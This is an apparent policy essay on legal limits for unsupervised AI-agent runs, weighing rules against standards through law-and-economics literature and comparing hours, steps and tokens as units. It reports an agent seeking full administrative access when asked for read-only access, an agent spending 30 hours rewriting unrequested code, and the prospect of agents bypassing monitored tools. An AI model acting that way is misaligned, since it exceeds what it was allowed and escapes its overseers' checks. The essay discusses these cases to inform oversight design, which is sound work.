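# Limits on How Long AI Agents May Run Without Human Review: Fixed Rules or Flexible Standards

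## What a limit on unsupervised operation would do

A limit on unsupervised operation is a legal maximum on how long an AI agent may keep working before a person reviews its work. An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a task by choosing and taking a series of actions, such as running code or calling other software. Agents now work for hours at a stretch, and some work for days. A legislature that wanted human oversight of agents could set a fixed number of hours, say eight, and forbid any agent to run longer without review. Or it could require oversight adequate to the risk and leave firms, regulators and courts to decide what that means in each case. Lawyers call this the choice between rules and standards, and it is much older than AI. The computer scientist Takayuki Osogami has already proposed regulating agents by the extent of their autonomous operation.

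There is no agreed definition of an AI agent. A workshop report by CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, says a system is more agentic the more complex its goals and surroundings are, and the more it plans, adapts and acts by itself. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) defines an agent, in terms researchers can apply to data, as an AI system with tools that let it act, for instance by running code or sending messages to other agents. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026), a study of European law, describes agents as pursuing complex goals over time "with only limited or intermittent human oversight". A duration limit, meaning a legal maximum on the time or number of actions between human reviews, would limit how intermittent that oversight could be.

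### One agent's night

One night in 2026, Kai Zhou, a software engineer at the self-driving company Nuro, started Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, at 10 p.m. It worked until 5 a.m. and left three pull requests for the morning. A pull request is a set of proposed changes to a program that colleagues can inspect before anyone adds it to the main version. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), written for Anthropic, reports the episode. Zhou's team gives such agents tasks with a measurable score. Overnight, an agent can study cases that the driving software missed, propose a change, test it in experiments and use the results to choose the next change.

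Each action the agent takes that night, such as opening a file, running a command or starting a test, is a step. Steps add up quickly. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes what OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, can do from one instruction in a codebase that OpenAI's engineers had specially prepared. The agent reproduces a reported bug, records a video of the failure, writes a fix, operates the application to check that the fix works, opens a pull request, answers comments on it, repairs the build if it breaks, and merges the change. It asks a person only when the work calls for judgement. Most of these stages take several steps, so repairing one bug can easily take dozens.

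A run is continuous work on a task from start to stop, so the agent's work from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. was one run. The unsupervised interval is the time or number of steps between one human review and the next. Zhou's began when he had given his instructions and ended when he looked at the results, so it lasted at least as long as the run and probably longer. Software checked the agent's work during the night. In what Anthropic calls auto mode, a classifier (a program that sorts actions into acceptable and risky) evaluates each action and blocks those that look harmful. But these checks did not end the unsupervised interval, because they were not human reviews.

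If the job had been larger, the agent could have divided it among sub-agents, which are agents that another agent starts to do part of its task. Since August 2026, Cursor, which makes a rival coding tool, has let each sub-agent work on its own virtual machine with a separate copy of the project, so that a group of them can test an app for bugs without interfering with each other. A job can also span several runs in sequence. When Anthropic experimented with long programming jobs, one agent planned, another wrote the code and a third evaluated it, and written notes carried the state of the work from one session to the next. Runs that share goals, notes or results in this way are linked runs. If Zhou's agent had stopped at 1 a.m. and a new one had started from its notes, a clock that timed each run separately would have shown three hours and then four for the same night's work.

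### How long agents work between interruptions

At the start of 2026, most stretches of agent work were very short. Anthropic timed "turns" in Claude Code, which run from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn took about 45 seconds. Only the longest turns changed in length. The longest one in a thousand lasted under 25 minutes in late September 2025 and over 45 minutes by early January 2026, then became somewhat shorter as a wave of new users arrived.

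By default, Claude Code used to ask its user to approve each action. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that from 14 August new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode, with the classifier replacing the prompts. Vorwerck reports that, across all Claude Code usage, Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions than under the old default. Anthropic doesn't give the times behind this ratio, so the length of a typical stretch remains unknown. Much of the increase presumably comes from the missing prompts alone. That still matters for a duration limit, because each prompt gave a person a chance to look, however briefly, at what the agent was about to do, and a vendor can lengthen the unsupervised interval by changing a default setting, without a new model.

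OpenAI's figures instead measure the total time that agents work on a person's behalf in a day. Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026) found in *The Shift to Agentic AI* that the median OpenAI employee had Codex working for 2.5 hours on 11 June 2026. At the 99th percentile the total was about 71 hours, which is possible only by running several agents at once; three agents working round the clock would total 72. Outside the company, roughly two thirds of Codex users never had two agents working at the same time in the week studied. These totals don't show how long any one run lasted, since 2.5 hours could be a single run or thirty runs of five minutes.

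Most of the evidence about the longest runs comes from companies that sell agents and pick their best cases. Lopopolo writes that single Codex runs at OpenAI regularly last six hours or more, often while the engineers sleep. In Anthropic's *Working at the frontier* (2026), Silas Alberti, who leads research at the coding company Cognition, says he told an agent at bedtime to keep going until he woke up, and found it still making progress eight hours later. He says earlier agents could stay on a task for a couple of minutes, maybe an hour. Cursor's *Share your experience with Long-running Agents* lists test runs of 25, 30 and 36 hours, and one customer reported in reply a run of more than 80 hours that added about 183,000 lines of code. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that a group of Cursor's agents spent an uninterrupted week building a web browser that the company's chief executive said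 "kind of works". By November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the product page for its newest general model, advertised engineering work that runs for days, with one lead agent coordinating hundreds of sub-agents or even more than a thousand.

OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that 25.6% of sampled individual users had given Codex at least one task of more than eight hours by May 2026. This figure is often cited with those above but isn't comparable to them, because the hours are a model's estimate of how long an experienced person would need. The agent may finish the same task in far less time.

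### What happens when the interval reaches the limit

Suppose a four-hour legal limit had applied on Zhou's night. At 2 a.m. the agent reaches a checkpoint, where it must stop until a person has reviewed its work. Zhou is asleep, so the run stays paused until he reads through the four hours of experiments and proposed changes, say at 8 a.m. He can then let the run resume, correct the instructions, undo some of the work, or end the run. If he lets it resume, the four-hour count restarts and the remaining three hours of work finish at 11 a.m., plus however long the review takes. Nuro loses six hours unless it pays someone to review the agent's work at 2 a.m.

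An eight-hour limit would not have affected that night's run, which took seven hours. The limit would have been reached just as Alberti woke up. If only working time counts, Cursor's 36-hour run would have reached four checkpoints, and the week of work on the browser about twenty.

A duration limit caps how long a mistake can go on before a person has the chance to notice it. Between checkpoints, an agent can still take any action that its permissions allow, which is why Nuro's engineers separately forbid the most dangerous commands, such as deleting whole directories. One of Cursor's customers described a run of more than 48 hours in which the agent produced decent work for the first seven hours, then spent over 30 more reorganising code that nobody had asked it to touch. An eight-hour checkpoint would have had the customer review the work near the start of the reorganisation. That might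 not have stopped the agent, because the customer had noticed the reorganisation under way, thought some good might come of it, and let it continue.

### Time-outs and caps that products already have

Stopping an agent after a set time is technically routine. Users already do it themselves, and the owner of another of the runs on Cursor's forum had capped it at three hours. Anthropic's *CLI commands*, a reference page for Claude Code, lists an option that limits the number of turns an agent may take when it runs without a user at the keyboard. *CLI Overview*, an unofficial guide to the same tool, also lists a maximum spend in dollars. Where no cap exists, customers ask for one. *Hard stop for long-running cloud agents*, a request on Cursor's forum, describes an automated agent that got stuck waiting for a response and ran for a whole weekend.

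Vendors also impose limits. AWS, Amazon's cloud-computing business, hosts other companies' agents and stops any background job on its standard service after eight hours, a limit that customers cannot change. Its purpose differs from that of an eight-hour rule that a legislature might write. AWS's *Configure Amazon Bedrock AgentCore lifecycle settings* describes the related time-outs, which customers can adjust, as a way to clear idle sessions and keep long ones from using resources indefinitely. The eight-hour quota does not require anyone to review the agent's work when time runs out, or prevent the customer from starting another job immediately. A vendor can also sell sessions that exceed its own limit. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Amazon began to offer sessions of up to 14 days alongside the eight-hour service.

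A few voluntary arrangements come closer to a legal checkpoint because they involve a person. Cursor's long-running agents propose a plan for the user to approve before work begins, but Cursor's *Introducing Long-running Agents* explains that other agents then check the work against the plan. In Claude Code's auto mode, the agent returns to manual approval after the classifier blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. An agent that is never blocked can run indefinitely under this rule.

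All of these limits serve the people who set them, who can lift them whenever a longer run looks worth the money. A legal limit on duration would bind a firm even if it wanted to let the agent continue. It would also protect people and companies other than the firm, such as customers whose data the agent handles or companies whose systems it can reach.

### The same duty as a rule and as a standard

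The duty could be written as a rule, also called a bright-line rule, whose content the lawmaker fixes before anyone acts. An example is "An agent must stop after eight hours until a person has reviewed its work." It could also be written as a standard, such as "A firm must review an agent's work as often as the risk requires." A regulator or court would then decide case by case, after the firm has acted, whether it reviewed the agent often enough. The EU's AI Act sets a standard where it calls for human oversight of high-risk AI systems in proportion to their risk.

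Some engineers already set themselves a standard of this kind. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, told Vorwerck that he leaves auto mode on for most jobs but checks each action by hand when an agent is working on live infrastructure. He weighs the time saved against what the agent might get wrong and how catastrophic that would be. He therefore lets an agent run unsupervised for about twenty minutes on one job but only a single step on another, a pattern that no fixed number of hours would reproduce.

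A fixed speed limit prohibits some safe driving and allows some dangerous driving. Suppose the limit on a town road is 50 kilometres an hour. A careful driver who does 60 on a dry, empty street at dawn breaks the limit but endangers nobody. This is over-inclusion, where a rule covers conduct that does not cause the harm it is meant to prevent. A driver who does 48 past a school in freezing fog obeys the limit but may well kill someone. This is under-inclusion, where a rule fails to cover conduct that does cause the harm. If the law required only "a safe speed", a court could in principle judge both drivers correctly, but the drivers would have to guess beforehand what the court would consider safe.

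An eight-hour limit on agents would stop some harmless work and miss some dangerous actions. Another team at Nuro uses an agent to reduce one program's memory use, and the limit would halt that agent after eight hours even if it were working on an isolated copy where it could damage nothing. The limit would not have applied to an incident that Anthropic describes from its own offices, in which someone asked Claude for read-only access to billing records and the agent tried to get a role with full administrative control of the account. The classifier blocked the attempt. Handling a request like that takes minutes, so a limit measured in hours would not have brought in a person in time.

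Three tests of whether a limit is a good law are how often it produces errors of coverage in these two directions, how easily firms can game it, and how easy it is to administer. A firm could game an eight-hour limit by ending every run at seven hours and fifty-nine minutes and starting a linked run from its notes. This would comply with the wording of the rule, but the work would continue as before. Ease of administration is the effort it takes a firm to know what the law requires and a regulator to find out whether the firm complied. An engineer can tell from a clock when a run reaches eight hours, and an inspector can check the times in a log. To apply "as often as the risk requires", both have to assess the risk, and they may disagree.

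## The economics of choosing between a rule and a standard

A law that costs less to administer often makes more errors of coverage. Economists compare administrative costs with the harm from these errors by expressing both in money. Ehrlich and Posner's *An Economic Analysis of Legal Rulemaking* (1974) examined how the form of a law affects legal costs and people's behaviour. Diver's *The Optimal Precision of Administrative Rules* (1983) used a list of costs loosely based on theirs and applied it to government agencies. Later writers mostly start from Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992), which drew on both papers.

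### When the law gets its content

For Kaplow, the only difference between a rule and a standard is whether the law gets its content before or after people act. Kaplow (1997), in *General Characteristics of Rules*, gives the example of water pollution. A rule might list the hazardous substances that nobody may release into the water supply, while a standard might forbid releasing hazardous substances and leave the courts to decide, after a release, whether the substance was hazardous. Somebody has to determine whether a chemical is hazardous in either case. The lawmaker does this once under the rule, but under the standard each firm has to predict the answer, and a court may then have to work it out again.

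A law worded as a standard can work almost like a rule. Kaplow treats a standard for dangerous substances as almost the same as a rule incorporating a recent government study if everyone knows that the courts will rely on that study. A duty to review agents "as often as the risk requires" could become a rule in the same way. If a regulator published guidance that eight hours without review was acceptable for coding agents, and courts followed it, firms would in practice have an eight-hour rule.

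A rule can also become more like a standard. Korobkin's *Behavioral Analysis and Legal Form* (2000) describes a hypothetical speed limit of 65 miles an hour that judges waive so often and unpredictably that drivers can't tell in advance what is legal. A duration limit with frequent one-off exemptions would have the same defect.

### Simple or complex is a separate choice

Kaplow separates the question of how many distinctions a law should draw from the question of whether to draw them before people act, as a rule does, or afterward, as a standard does. A rule can therefore be as subtle as a standard, and a law on unsupervised agents could be a simple rule, a complex rule, a simple standard or a complex standard.

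| | Content fixed beforehand | Content settled afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Simple | No agent may run for more than eight hours without review. | Review must be adequate, and a court asks only whether the firm reviewed as often as similar firms do. |
| Complex | A table gives a different limit for each combination of permissions, type of data and past error rate. | Review must be adequate, and a court weighs everything known about the agent, the task and the people it could harm. |

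Courts seldom carry out the thorough inquiry that a complex standard permits. Kaplow points out that in an ordinary negligence dispute over a modest sum, the parties don't commission numerous expert studies and the court doesn't spend long considering every possibility. Tax codes are far more detailed than anything a jury would produce if asked what tax a person ought to pay. A court in a hurry could well judge agents more crudely under a standard than under a good table of limits.

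Diver illustrates the trade-offs of each form with a 1959 American rule that barred commercial pilots from flying once they reached 60. He compares it with a ban on any pilot who "poses an unreasonable risk of an accident" and with a set of tables that disqualify pilots according to age, experience, blood pressure, eyesight and other factors. He judges all three by their transparency (whether everyone understands the words the same way), accessibility (how easily people can apply them to a real situation) and congruence (whether the results match the policy's aim).

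Everyone can understand a rule that bars pilots from flying after their sixtieth birthday, but it grounds many safe pilots and may leave some dangerous ones flying. A standard that bars pilots who pose an "unreasonable risk" seems to fit the policy's aim, but people will interpret it differently. A rule based on tables may sort pilots accurately, but applying it takes a great deal of work.

Adding exceptions to the simple rule brings back the same difficulty. If especially fit pilots may fly after 60, the law has to define "fit". "Reasonably healthy" is vague, while Diver's mock alternative, the ability to press 150 pounds and run five miles in 40 minutes, is clear but has little to do with flying. Handling exemption requests can also use up much of the effort the simple rule was supposed to save. An eight-hour limit with a waiver for "low-risk" agents would need a definition of low risk,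 and presumably staff to read the applications.

Detail is most useful where harm varies greatly between cases and the people affected can learn the details easily. Kaplow gives the example of complicated rules about which roads trucks may use to carry hazardous materials. Most drivers never carry such materials and ignore the rules, while firms that often carry them take the trouble to learn the rules. A firm whose agents never work for more than ten minutes could likewise ignore a detailed table of limits for overnight runs.

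### The cost comparison

Writing a rule takes a lot of work because the lawmaker has to decide in advance how the law should treat many situations. Writing a standard takes less because those decisions are left until a case arises, but they may then have to be made repeatedly. Korobkin describes the costs of rules as "front loaded" and those of standards as "back loaded".

Let a case be one occasion on which a firm has to decide how often to review an agent's work. Each case has a compliance cost, which is what the firm spends on finding out what the law requires. It has an enforcement cost, which covers inspections and disputes, averaged over all cases including the many that nobody ever inspects. And it has an error cost, which is the damage done when the law stops harmless work or lets harmful work continue. A simplified version of Kaplow's comparison is then:

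Total cost = drafting cost + number of cases × (compliance cost + enforcement cost + error cost)

The rule and the standard cost the same when the extra money spent on drafting the rule equals what it saves over all the cases:

Break-even number of cases = (drafting cost of rule − drafting cost of standard) ÷ (cost per case under standard − cost per case under rule)

In a hypothetical example, a rule costs $5 million to draft and $20 a case, while a standard costs $500,000 to draft and $200 a case. The $200 might consist of $150 for engineers' and lawyers' time and $50 for a 1% chance of a $5,000 enforcement proceeding. The rule costs $4.5 million more to draft but saves $180 a case, so it is cheaper above 25,000 cases.

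These figures hold only if errors under the rule and the standard are equally costly. If the rule's errors of coverage cost $150 more per case than the standard's errors, the saving shrinks to $30 per case, and the rule is cheaper only above 150,000 cases.

| Number of cases | Standard | Rule | Rule with $150 of extra errors a case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | $2.5 million | $5.2 million | $6.7 million |
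| 25,000 | $5.5 million | $5.5 million | $9.25 million |
| 100,000 | $20.5 million | $7 million | $22 million |
| 150,000 | $30.5 million | $8 million | $30.5 million |
| 200,000 | $40.5 million | $9 million | $39 million |

If the rule's extra errors cost more than $180 a case, it never becomes the cheaper form. Each additional case then increases the loss.

Standards lead to errors too, even if courts apply them perfectly, because firms have to act before the court rules. Kaplow argues that conduct is more likely to follow the law when people can cheaply find out how it applies to them. A firm can look up an eight-hour limit in a minute, but it may have to pay a lawyer to study earlier cases to predict what a court will consider adequate review. Some firms won't bother, and their agents will go without reviews that the court would have required.

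Earlier decisions can make a standard cheaper to apply. Korobkin imagines a law requiring landlords to provide "habitable" apartments. If a court decides that an apartment without heating is not habitable, and later courts treat that as settled, the standard now contains a small rule. Suppose that in the invented example such decisions cut the standard's cost from $200 to $50 a case after the first 10,000 cases. The break-even point, leaving out the extra errors, rises from 25,000 cases to 100,000. Assuming that the standard's cost per case is constant will therefore tend to favour the rule.

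The legal scholar Eric Posner (not Ehrlich's co-author) doubts in *Standards, Rules, and Social Norms* that legislatures can make this calculation. They would need to know the cost of drafting, the cost of enforcement, the price of legal advice, and the probability of an accident both when people know the law and when they don't. A legislature that held hearings to learn all this would have learned enough to write the rule, so it would never choose a standard. If it wanted to hold smaller hearings, it would first have to find out whether they were worth the expense, and so on without end. He observes that in practice legislatures mostly copy earlier laws.

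His objection is stronger for some of the figures than for others. A legislature can know roughly whether it faces thousands of cases or millions without knowing how many hours an agent can safely run. But to estimate how serious a limit's errors would be, it needs to know a good deal about when agents do harm, which is most of what it would need to know to choose the limit.

### A rule that goes out of date

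A rule can recover its drafting cost only through cases that arise before it goes out of date. Korobkin gives the example of a safety device that is too expensive to be worth installing one year and cheap enough the next. A rule allowing manufacturers to leave it out would be right only in the first year, while a standard requiring every safety precaution that is worth its cost would be right in both. A lawmaker can amend the rule, but Diver notes that amending it is expensive and that the outdated rule does damage in the meantime.

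At 10,000 cases a year, the hypothetical rule takes two and a half years to repay its extra drafting cost. If it goes out of date after two years, the standard would have been cheaper. If the rule also adds $150 in errors per case, it would have to stay accurate for fifteen years to break even.

A rule that needs frequent redrafting can still cost less than a standard if it applies to enough cases. If the legislature pays the full $5 million to redraft the rule every two years, redrafting costs $2.5 million a year. At 10,000 cases a year, the rule costs $2.7 million annually, compared with $2 million for a standard that is already in place. At 100,000 cases a year, the rule costs $4.5 million and the standard $20 million. This assumes that the rule makes no more errors than the standard and that the legislature redrafts it on schedule.

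AI agents can change enough within months to make a rule outdated. A law drafted early in 2026 on the assumption that users approve each of a coding agent's actions would have been out of date by mid-August, when automatic checking became the default on many accounts. If agents become more reliable, a fixed limit will also interrupt too much harmless work, and if firms give them wider permissions, it may let them run too long without review.

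### Firms that know more than the regulator

Kaplow assumes that a regulator can find out what compliance would cost. *Rules and Standards When Compliance Costs Are Private Information* (Kotowski, Weisbach and Zeckhauser, 2014) considers what happens when only the firms know. Its main example is bank capital requirements, but the model applies to any requirement to take care for the benefit of others.

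In an example with invented numbers, a regulator is considering requiring a human-review checkpoint for agents every four hours. Each checkpoint prevents $100 of expected harm to people outside the firm. It costs $40 at a firm that already has engineers on duty overnight and $200 at a firm that would have to pay someone to get up during the night. Society therefore gains from checkpoints at the first firm and loses from them at the second. But the regulator can't tell which firms are which, and under the model's assumptions, the regulator must set one requirement for all of them.

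Under a rule, the regulator has to guess whether more than 62.5% of firms have the lower cost. If they do, the checkpoint's average cost is below $100 and it is worth requiring. If the regulator guesses wrong, it either imposes a wasteful rule or fails to impose a useful one.

Under a standard, the firms act first. They know that the regulator wants adequate review but not exactly what it will demand, so each chooses how often to review based on its own costs. The regulator infers from these choices how much reviews cost across the industry, then sets the requirement. Every firm still faces the same requirement, but the regulator has better information when setting it than it would under a rule.

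This information costs firms money. Some will hire night staff they turn out not to need, while others will do too little and have to rebuild their systems. Kotowski and colleagues find that standards therefore do better when such adjustments are cheap and the regulator is very uncertain about the firms' costs.

A large firm can also mislead the regulator. If a single bank dominates the market and raising capital later would be very expensive, the bank can deliberately hold too little. The regulator then concludes that forcing the bank to change would cost more than the change is worth, and does not intervene. A rule announced beforehand avoids this problem if the regulator would really enforce it. When there are many small firms, no single firm can affect the regulator's conclusions, and the standard usually yields useful information.

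Companies' influence over the regulator would depend largely on whether the duty fell on those that use agents or those that sell them. Many companies use agents, but few are large enough to influence a regulator by their own behaviour. Only a few companies sell the leading agents, and if they had the duty, one could design its product around runs that last for days and then argue that adding checkpoints would mean rebuilding it.

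A third option in the same model is to charge firms for the harm. If firms had to pay $100 for each checkpoint they skipped, the firm with night staff would do the $40 review and the other would pay. The regulator wouldn't need to know either firm's costs, but it would still need to know how much harm a checkpoint prevents, which may be the hardest number to find for agents.

### Too much care or too little

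Calfee and Craswell (1985) show that a firm that doesn't know what a standard requires may take risks instead of being cautious, even if it cares only about its average profit. They wrote *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards* as a working paper at the US Federal Trade Commission. Craswell and Calfee published their analysis as an article in 1986.

In their model, a firm chooses how much risk to impose on others. Let that choice be x, the hours between reviews of an agent. B(x) is the firm's benefit from an interval of that length, and L(x) is the expected harm to others. The best interval for society, x*, is the one at which another hour would add as much harm as benefit. The firm doesn't know where a court will draw the line, so it faces a probability F(x) that the court will find an interval of x hours too long. If a firm that loses has to pay for all the harm, its expected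 profit is:

B(x) − F(x) × L(x)

At the socially best interval, the firm's gain from adding a little more time, per hour added, is:

[1 − F(x*)] × L′(x*) − F′(x*) × L(x*)

L′ is the extra harm from one more hour, and F′ is the increase in the probability of losing. The term before the minus sign is an incentive to take too little care, because the firm keeps the whole benefit of a longer interval but may never have to pay for the harm. The term after it is an incentive to take too much care, because a longer interval makes the firm more likely to pay for all the harm.

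Suppose, again with invented numbers, that reviewing every eight hours is best for society. The expected harm is then $1,000, and one more hour between reviews would add $200. The firm thinks the court is equally likely to draw the line anywhere between zero and 16 hours, so it expects a 50% chance of losing at eight hours and another 6.25 percentage points for each extra hour. If it waits one more hour, it expects to avoid paying for half of the added harm, or $100, while the higher risk of losing costs it 6.25% of $1,000, or $62.50, so it will review too seldom.

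Now suppose that the firm is more certain and expects the line to fall between six and ten hours. Its chance of losing at eight hours is still 50%, but each extra hour raises that chance by 25 percentage points, which costs it $250. In this example, moderate uncertainty makes the firm review more often than it should, while great uncertainty makes it review too rarely.

The result also depends on how much a losing firm has to pay. Suppose an agent deletes a customer's records over twelve hours and the court decides that someone should have checked after eight. The court could charge the firm for all the lost records or only for those lost in the last four hours. If firms pay only for the extra harm, a slight violation costs them almost nothing, and Calfee and Craswell show that uncertainty then leads firms to take too little care, never too much.

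The usual remedy in the economics of deterrence is to divide the penalty by the probability of punishment, which would double it here. Doubling works if firms pay only for the extra harm. If they pay for all the harm, doubling makes the overcautious firm in the example even more cautious, and the court would do better to charge that firm about 57% of the harm.

A new duty of "adequate oversight" would probably be very uncertain at first, since no court would have applied it to agents. On these figures, the duty would be weakest in its first years and would become stricter in practice as court decisions reduced the uncertainty. If agents changed so much that the old decisions no longer seemed relevant, the uncertainty could grow again.

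Large firms may prefer to avoid the uncertainty. Baker and Raskolnikov argue in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law* that greater uncertainty increases the chance that a regulator will disapprove of what a firm has done, with no matching benefit if the firm has done more than enough. They are therefore not surprised that big corporations ask agencies to clarify vague standards and will accept clear rules even if they are less favourable.

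### Predictable errors of judgement

Calfee and Craswell assume that a firm estimates its chances correctly. Korobkin draws on psychological research to ask what changes when people make predictable mistakes. People tend to interpret ambiguous facts in their own favour, which psychologists call self-serving bias. In one set of experiments, subjects playing the plaintiff or the defendant read the same description of a lawsuit, and each group thought the facts favoured its own side. Under a standard, a firm with this bias will believe that its oversight is adequate when a neutral judge would not. It will also be slower to settle, because both sides expect to win. An eight-hour limit leaves much less room for either mistake.

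Judges and juries are also prone to hindsight bias. Once people know that something happened, they overestimate how likely it seemed beforehand, and Korobkin reports that even well-trained decision-makers have difficulty avoiding this. Many cases about agents would reach court because an agent had done damage. A judge who knows that an agent wiped a database at 3 a.m. may find it obvious that someone should have checked at midnight, even if a thousand similar runs had gone well. Korobkin expects the bias to make standards too strict in practice. A judge applying a fixed limit only needs to establish when the last review took place.

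He suggests that the bias does less damage when a standard refers to industry practice than when it requires reasonable conduct. A standard based on industry practice is also cheaper to follow, because a firm can look at what its competitors do instead of studying the risks and costs itself. For agents, such a standard would give vendors considerable influence over the law, since industry practice partly follows the settings they choose. Firms would also comply with it even if they all let their agents run too long without review.

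Rules make clear what the community expects, which encourages considerate people to comply even when no one is checking. But they may also suggest that anything within the limit is acceptable. Korobkin's example is a ban on noise above 100 decibels at night, after which even considerate neighbours may feel free to play music at 99. Similarly, an engineer who used to check an agent every two hours might check less often once the law allowed eight hours between checks.

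Korobkin concludes that neither form is better in general. Some economic considerations favour rules and others favour standards, and the same is true of behavioural considerations. He thinks the choice between the two is itself better guided by a standard, and that scholars can probably offer lawmakers only a list of factors to weigh.

### What the theory implies for agents

Agent runs are numerous and similar in form, whatever the task. Diver expects agencies with many cases to choose clear rules. Of four federal agencies he had studied, the Mine Safety and Health Administration had both the largest caseload and the most transparent standard for penalties. Four agencies are not much evidence, but the cost comparison also favors clear rules when there are many cases.

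Counting runs overstates the advantage, however. A firm is more likely to write a policy for each kind of task and apply it to every run of that kind than to consult a lawyer each time an agent starts, so the number of cases is closer to the number of policies. But the cost of errors grows with every run, so a small error per run can matter more than a large saving on legal advice. If a limit's mistakes cost an average of $1.50 a run and each policy covers a hundred runs, the errors cost $150 a case, enough in the invented example to raise the break-even point from 25,000 cases to 150,000.

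Variation in stakes between runs is usually seen as a reason to prefer a standard. Diver uses the example of pollution, where the same discharge may do much more harm in one stream than in another. He says lawmakers in such situations will prefer either flexible or intricate formulas, and an intricate formula can be a rule. If drafters know in advance which features make a run dangerous, such as permission to delete data or spend money, they can account for them in a table of limits. A standard is more useful for dangers that nobody can identify until the agent encounters them.

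Rapid change is a stronger argument for a standard, because a more detailed rule has more parts that can go out of date. This argument would be weaker if a regulator could revise the limits quickly and cheaply without returning to the legislature.

Legislators may have a less public-spirited reason to prefer a standard. Diver notes that the more people have to agree on a law, and the more their values differ, the vaguer its wording tends to be. A requirement of "adequate oversight" could win votes from members who want a review every hour and from members who want none. Firms, regulators and courts would then have to settle how often to review, and might have to do so many times.

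## What the limit would count: hours, steps, computation or task length

The limits in the examples so far have all been in hours. A lawmaker could instead count an agent's steps, only the steps that affect something outside it, the computation it uses, or the time a skilled person would need for the same work. Some of these are much easier to observe than others. They also change at different rates as hardware and models improve, so the unit affects how quickly a limit goes out of date.

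### Hours

Clock time measures how long an agent has gone without a person looking at its work. The firm, the vendor and the company hosting the agent can read it from a log, and the host can enforce a limit automatically, as AWS does with its eight-hour cut-off. The law would still have to specify whether time spent waiting counts. The agent described on Cursor's forum that got stuck for a weekend would have used up an eight-hour allowance about six times while doing nothing.

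For some harms, elapsed time is the right thing to count. If an agent accidentally makes a customer database public, the damage grows until somebody notices, even if the agent has stopped. But hours are a poor guide to how much an agent has done. An agent that takes a step every 20 seconds takes 1,440 steps in eight hours, and on hardware twice as fast it could take 2,880.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, finds that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives no exact times, because they vary so much with the agent's setup and with the company whose computers run the model. Under a limit counted in hours, two firms could therefore give the same task to the same model, and only one of them would reach the limit.

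An hourly limit also becomes more lenient as agents get faster, even if nobody amends it. An agent working at four times human speed can do 32 hours of human work in eight hours. If its speed doubles, it can do 64 hours of work in the same time, and the reviewer has twice as much to check.

### Steps

Faster hardware doesn't change the number of steps in a task. In *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026) describe an agent's work as a path of steps, each a call to the language model, a use of a tool or a delegation to another agent. They have seen paths ranging from a handful of steps to thousands. The same agent may also take a different number of steps when it repeats a task.

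One example is a customer-service agent that takes five steps: it retrieves a support ticket, looks up the customer's account, drafts a reply, checks it against a policy and sends it. A law that counted only the use of tools would leave out the drafting, and one that counted only steps with an effect outside the company would include just the sending. The company could get any of these numbers from its own logs, but a regulator couldn't compare two companies unless both used the same definition of a step.

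A step limit can become more lenient as models improve, just as an hourly limit does when hardware gets faster. METR attributes much of agents' speed to their taking fewer actions than people, since they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. If the next model needs half as many steps for the same job, a limit of 1,000 steps allows twice as much work.

A single step can also contain almost any amount of activity. An agent that can run code could write a script that sends ten thousand emails, then run it as one step. Kaptein and colleagues warn that an agent could write its own function for sending email and so bypass the tool its company monitors. The company can therefore count outside effects more reliably where they occur, for example at its mail server, than from the agent's list of commands.

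### Tokens and computation

A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word, that a model reads or writes. Vendors commonly charge by the token, so both vendor and customer usually know the count. Faster hardware doesn't change the count, but better models do more with fewer tokens. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested OpenAI's model without written reasoning and roughly estimates that it succeeds about half the time on tasks that would take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The same team's earlier median forecast was that models could pass seven minutes by 2028.

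Computation is harder to observe than tokens, because a customer doesn't normally see how many arithmetical operations the vendor's machines perform. Osogami (2025), in *AI Agents Should be Regulated*, gives four reasons against limiting the computation that an agent uses while it works:

- Researchers know less about how ability grows with this computation than with the computation used in training, and the relationship depends on the model and the task.
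- Several people can run the same agent without knowing about each other, and each extra copy makes it likelier that one finds a dangerous shortcut.
- It is often unclear where one run ends, because an agent can store results for another agent to use.
- An agent that keeps learning can train itself to do in one go what used to take a long search, so the same ability later needs little computation.

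A limit on steps has the same problems with separate copies and stored results. Counting steps has a clearer advantage when an agent learns to reason with less computation, because the agent must still make each payment or send each message, however quickly it plans.

Most existing thresholds, including the EU's, count the computation used to train a model. Osogami would keep such thresholds as one part of regulation but thinks they miss agents whose abilities come largely from reasoning during a run.

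### A step limit that rises with evidence

Osogami's proposal comes closest to a legal limit on steps. It addresses existential risk, meaning human extinction or an irreversible global catastrophe, rather than harms such as deleted files or leaked records. Researchers often judge an action's safety by the state of the world in which the agent takes it, but Osogami argues that nobody can observe enough of the real world to do this, or say which features would precede a catastrophe. An agent's designers do know what actions it can take, and the agent can record each one it takes.

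Designers would first exclude any action that could be catastrophic by itself, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining danger is that individually harmless actions add up to something harmful. Osogami calls a sequence of actions "acceptable" if its existential risk is low and "strongly acceptable" if the risk is very low. An agent may take T steps in a row once there is enough evidence that all sequences of T−1 steps are strongly acceptable. If it hasn't finished after T steps, it can consult a person and continue under careful supervision. Once runs of T steps have gone well for long enough, they can serve as evidence for allowing T+1 steps.

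Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as requests to other software and interactions with people or machines, and ignoring internal reasoning. He leaves open exactly which actions to include.

For several agents working together, Osogami replaces the sequence of actions with a tree or a more general graph that records how each agent's actions depend on the others'. The same rule then applies to the total number of actions, so a graph of N actions is acceptable if all graphs of N−1 actions are strongly acceptable. If one program coordinates the agents, it can keep the count. Otherwise the agents have to report their actions to one another. Osogami says he has no solution for agents that end up collaborating by chance.

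A developer, or a company deploying an agent, would file three things with a regulator:

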